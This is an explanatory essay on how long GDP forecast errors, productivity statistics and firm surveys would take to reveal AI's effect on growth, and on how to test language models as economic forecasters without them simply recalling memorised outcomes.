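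The economists were less certain than past forecast errors would suggest. Their pooled forecasts for 2025 to 2029 ran from 0.7 percent at the 10th percentile to 4.6 percent at the 90th, a range 3.8 points wide. CBO's five-year growth forecasts have had an RMSE of 1.1, which implies an 80 percent range 2.8 points wide if errors are normally distributed. Under the rapid scenario, the economists' range was 5.2 points wide.

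Official forecasts allow for much less. CBO expects growth to average 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036. According to *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*, from the think tank American Enterprise Institute, this assumes that AI adds only 0.1 percentage points to productivity growth, while the administration expects growth of 3.0 percent. In September 2026, FOMC participants' median projection was 2.3 percent for 2026, 2.4 percent for 2027 and 2.2 percent for 2028, according to *美联储FOMC经济预期*, a report in the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报. In March, the participants had raised their median for longer-run growth from 1.8 to 2.0 percent. These medians do not separate the effect of AI from other influences.

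Academic estimates of AI's contribution to total factor productivity (output per unit of labor and capital combined) vary widely. Karger and colleagues cite Acemoglu (2024), who put it at about 0.07 percentage points a year, and Aghion and Bunel (2024), who put it at 0.5 to 1.3 points. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains that both multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks, so their estimates differ only because they used different values for these inputs.

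*Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as saying that AI could push growth to 10 to 15 percent a year. Moll and Imas consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and regard 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline.

The table shows how long each of these effects would take to detect if forecasters had allowed for none of it.

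| Effect on annual growth | Points | Years to detect, RMSE 1.7 | Years to detect, RMSE 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO's allowance for AI | 0.1 | 2,270 | 1,130 |
| Aghion and Bunel, low estimate | 0.5 | 91 | 45 |
| Karger and colleagues, rapid scenario minus overall forecast, 2025–2029 | 0.8 | 35 | 18 |
| Aghion and Bunel, high estimate | 1.3 | 13 | 6.7 |
| Moll and Imas, 4.5 percent growth against the FOMC's longer-run 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 1.8 |

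GDP errors can therefore settle the dispute over explosive growth quickly. If growth reached 10 percent against a forecast of 2 percent, the error would be more than four times the RMSE in the first year. GDP errors can't settle the dispute between Acemoglu and the low end of Aghion and Bunel's range within a working lifetime. An effect that takes that long to detect can still be important. Karger and colleagues calculate that real GDP in 2050 would be 25 percent larger under the economists' rapid scenario than in the economists' overall forecast.

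(Some surveys offer nothing to test. In a Financial Times survey of 94 economists, 54 percent expected significant gains from AI in many or nearly all G20 economies over the next decade, as 冷眸 (2026), in *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美*, reports. That is a share of respondents, with no growth rate to compare with an outcome.)

### Errors measure only the surprise

Forecasters who already expect AI to raise growth will show smaller errors when it does:

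average error = (AI's actual effect − the effect in the forecast) + the average of all other errors

If growth averages 2.5 percent over the next decade, it would be about 0.7 points above CBO's forecasts on average and about 0.5 points below the administration's.

Forecasters also learn from their errors. If AI permanently adds one percentage point to growth and forecasters close 30 percent of the remaining gap each year, their average errors in successive years are 1.0, 0.7, 0.49 and so on. The chance that the test detects the shift peaks after about four years, at 12 percent if the RMSE is 1.7 and 18 percent if it is 1.2, and then declines.

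Forecasters have already begun to account for AI in their growth forecasts. In June 2026 the Fed staff expected growth slightly above the economy's potential in 2027 and 2028, citing strong productivity growth and more AI-related capital spending, according to Kitco News' *FOMC minutes show a Fed united on rates and communications* (2026). CBO (2026) also expects generative AI to support growth in those years, but lists slower labor force growth among the offsetting forces. AI could therefore raise productivity as CBO expects without visibly changing GDP growth.

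Growth above forecast would not show that AI was the cause either. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that information technology added about 0.65 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth in the late 1990s. That estimate is at most a quarter of the typical error in next-year growth forecasts at the time.

AI spending could also cause large errors in the other direction. Macroeconomists surveyed in December 2026 saw little risk of a recession soon, but named a collapse in AI spending as the most likely cause of the next one, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026). Early in 2026, Lawder and Cowan reported predictions from administration officials that first-quarter growth could exceed 6 percent amid rising investment in factories and AI data centers. In July the Federal Reserve put first-quarter growth at 2.1 percent. Growth fell short partly because much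 AI equipment is imported, and GDP counts only domestic production.

Data revisions can be as large as the estimated effects of AI on growth. The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026) notes that statisticians had revised growth in the first half of the year from 1.8 to 2.4 percent. The revision adds about 0.3 percentage points to growth for 2026 as a whole, three times CBO's annual allowance for AI.

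### Where an effect could show sooner

Labor productivity, or output per hour worked, removes the influence of immigration and retirement on GDP. The Federal Reserve reports that US business productivity grew 2.1 percent a year from late 2019 to early 2026, against 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019, and calls AI's contribution "modest to date". In the Fed staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also find small effects on aggregate productivity so far, and think the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate generative AI. They find clearer signs of AI's effects in particular sectors, such as rapid growth at AI companies and higher prices for memory chips.

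Firm surveys can pick up smaller effects because they compare thousands of companies over the same period, and a recession or an oil shock hits most of them. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. Over the next three years, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent.

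Spread evenly, the expected rise in output is about 0.27 points a year, and GDP forecast errors are so large that confirming it would take 160 to 320 years. Repeating the survey could check it in three years, but the survey records executives' impressions, not measured output. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't can also mislead. 冷眸 cites an OECD study of 15 countries in which firms using AI were often more productive, partly because they already had better staff and technology.

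### Language models as forecasters

AI systems can also be tested as forecasters by comparing their record with that of professional forecasters. In most published comparisons, language models do as well as the professionals or slightly better, but most of this evidence comes from years that the models' training text already covered.

*Artificial Intelligence and Inflation Forecasts* (Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici, 2024) used Google's PaLM model to forecast US inflation for 2019 to 2023. The model's mean squared errors were lower than those of the Survey of Professional Forecasters in most years and at almost all horizons. *Simulating the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Hansen and colleagues, 2025) gave a model the data available at the time and descriptions of real survey participants. The simulated participants were often more accurate than the real ones, particularly at medium and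 long horizons.

*Prompting for Policy* (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 50 quarterly rounds of the ECB's forecaster survey, from 2013 to 2025. The model forecast euro-area inflation, growth and unemployment at four horizons, using more than 2,000 personas that described the expert it should imitate. It was about as accurate as the human panel, including on 2024 and 2025 data it had not seen, and the personas made no measurable difference.

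*Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) uses personas to test a theory about the 2021 inflation surge. Each model received the same data vintage and instructions with two different personas, one with professional memories of the 1970s and one who had known only the calm decades after 1984. Holding everything else constant is a good way to isolate the effect of the persona, but it doesn't rule out recall, because a persona that remembers high inflation may make it easier for a model to reproduce the high number from its training data.

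Other kinds of AI have had mixed results. *Deep-π* (2026) compares a neural network trained on economic data with twelve quarterly rounds of the US survey from 2021 to 2023, at a horizon of twelve months. In early 2021 the professionals expected inflation of 2.2 percent, but it reached 7.3 percent, an error of +5.1 points. Two versions of the network forecast 3.8 and 3.9 percent, so their errors were about a third smaller. The professionals then forecast the fall in inflation better. Twelve overlapping one-year forecasts provide little more than three separate years of evidence, and they are not real-time forecasts for the network, which was built after the surge.

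*LGB+* (2026) compares professional forecasters with machine-learning models on US growth and inflation, including a model based on the transformer design that language models use. Its post-pandemic sample ends in early 2025 and has 13 quarters for growth and 17 for inflation. The paper concludes that survey forecasters' judgement and real-time information give them an edge over purely statistical methods when policy shifts change how the economy behaves.

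### Forecasting or remembering

A language model trained on text about 2021 can "forecast" that year's inflation surge by recalling it. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) found that models could reproduce exact values of key economic statistics from before their training cutoff, the date when their training text ends. Telling the models to ignore information from after the forecast date did not solve the problem.

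Memorizing the outcome of a single year can lower an AI model's RMSE without making it a better forecaster. A model that had memorized the outcome for 2020 and otherwise made the same errors as the professionals would have an RMSE for current-year growth of 1.2 instead of 1.7, a reduction of 31 percent. Models are also especially likely to have memorized extreme years, because newspapers and economists wrote most about them.

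Researchers have found ways to detect when a model recalls past outcomes. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) asks a model about a past outcome without giving it any information from the time, and measures how much probability it puts on definite answers rather than on not knowing. For Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, this measure was clearly positive for years before the model's December 2023 cutoff and fell to almost zero in the year after. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) compares GPT-3.5 with the later GPT-4o over the period after GPT-3.5's cutoff. If GPT-4o does better only in that period, recall is a likely reason, although GPT-4o may simply be the better model.

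Testing a model only on outcomes after its training cutoff removes the problem but leaves very few observations. By December 2026, a model with a December 2023 cutoff could be tested on only two complete years, 2024 and 2025, so its RMSE would have a standard error of about 50 percent. Newer models have even shorter records, and developers have usually replaced a model by the time its record is long enough to be useful.

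A short record will probably also lack a crisis. If crises come one year in twenty, a two-year record has a 90 percent chance of containing none, and a five-year record has a 77 percent chance. In the earlier mixture of calm and crisis years, a model tested only in calm years would appear about 26 percent more accurate than it is. Comparing its result with the professionals' published 1.7, which includes 2020, would be even more misleading.

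### What a fair test needs

The safest way to test an AI forecaster is to record its forecasts before the outcomes exist. Researchers would fix the model version, instructions and data sources in advance, and publish each forecast with its date. Fixing the instructions matters because someone who tries hundreds of prompts and reports the best one is partly reporting luck. For a fair comparison, the model and professional forecasters need the same data vintage, deadline, outcomes, growth convention and horizons. The model should give ranges as well as single numbers, so that researchers can check how often outcomes fall within the ranges.

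Tests on past years can still identify bad models quickly, but they need real-time data, checks for memorized outcomes, and separate results for the years before and after the model's training cutoff. The same precautions apply when a language model combines the forecasts of experts in the ECB survey, as in *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* (2025), because a model that has memorized the outcome can pick out the experts who turned out to be right.

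Even a clean test could take many years to show that a model forecasts better than professionals. Suppose the model's true RMSE is 10 percent lower than theirs, and the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.9, similar to that between professional forecasters. Comparing squared errors year by year, researchers would need about 150 independent forecasts for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the model's RMSE were 20 percent lower, they would need about 45. Researchers could collect these sooner by using forecasts for many countries, but a global shock such as the pandemic hits most countries in the same year, so the errors would not be fully independent.
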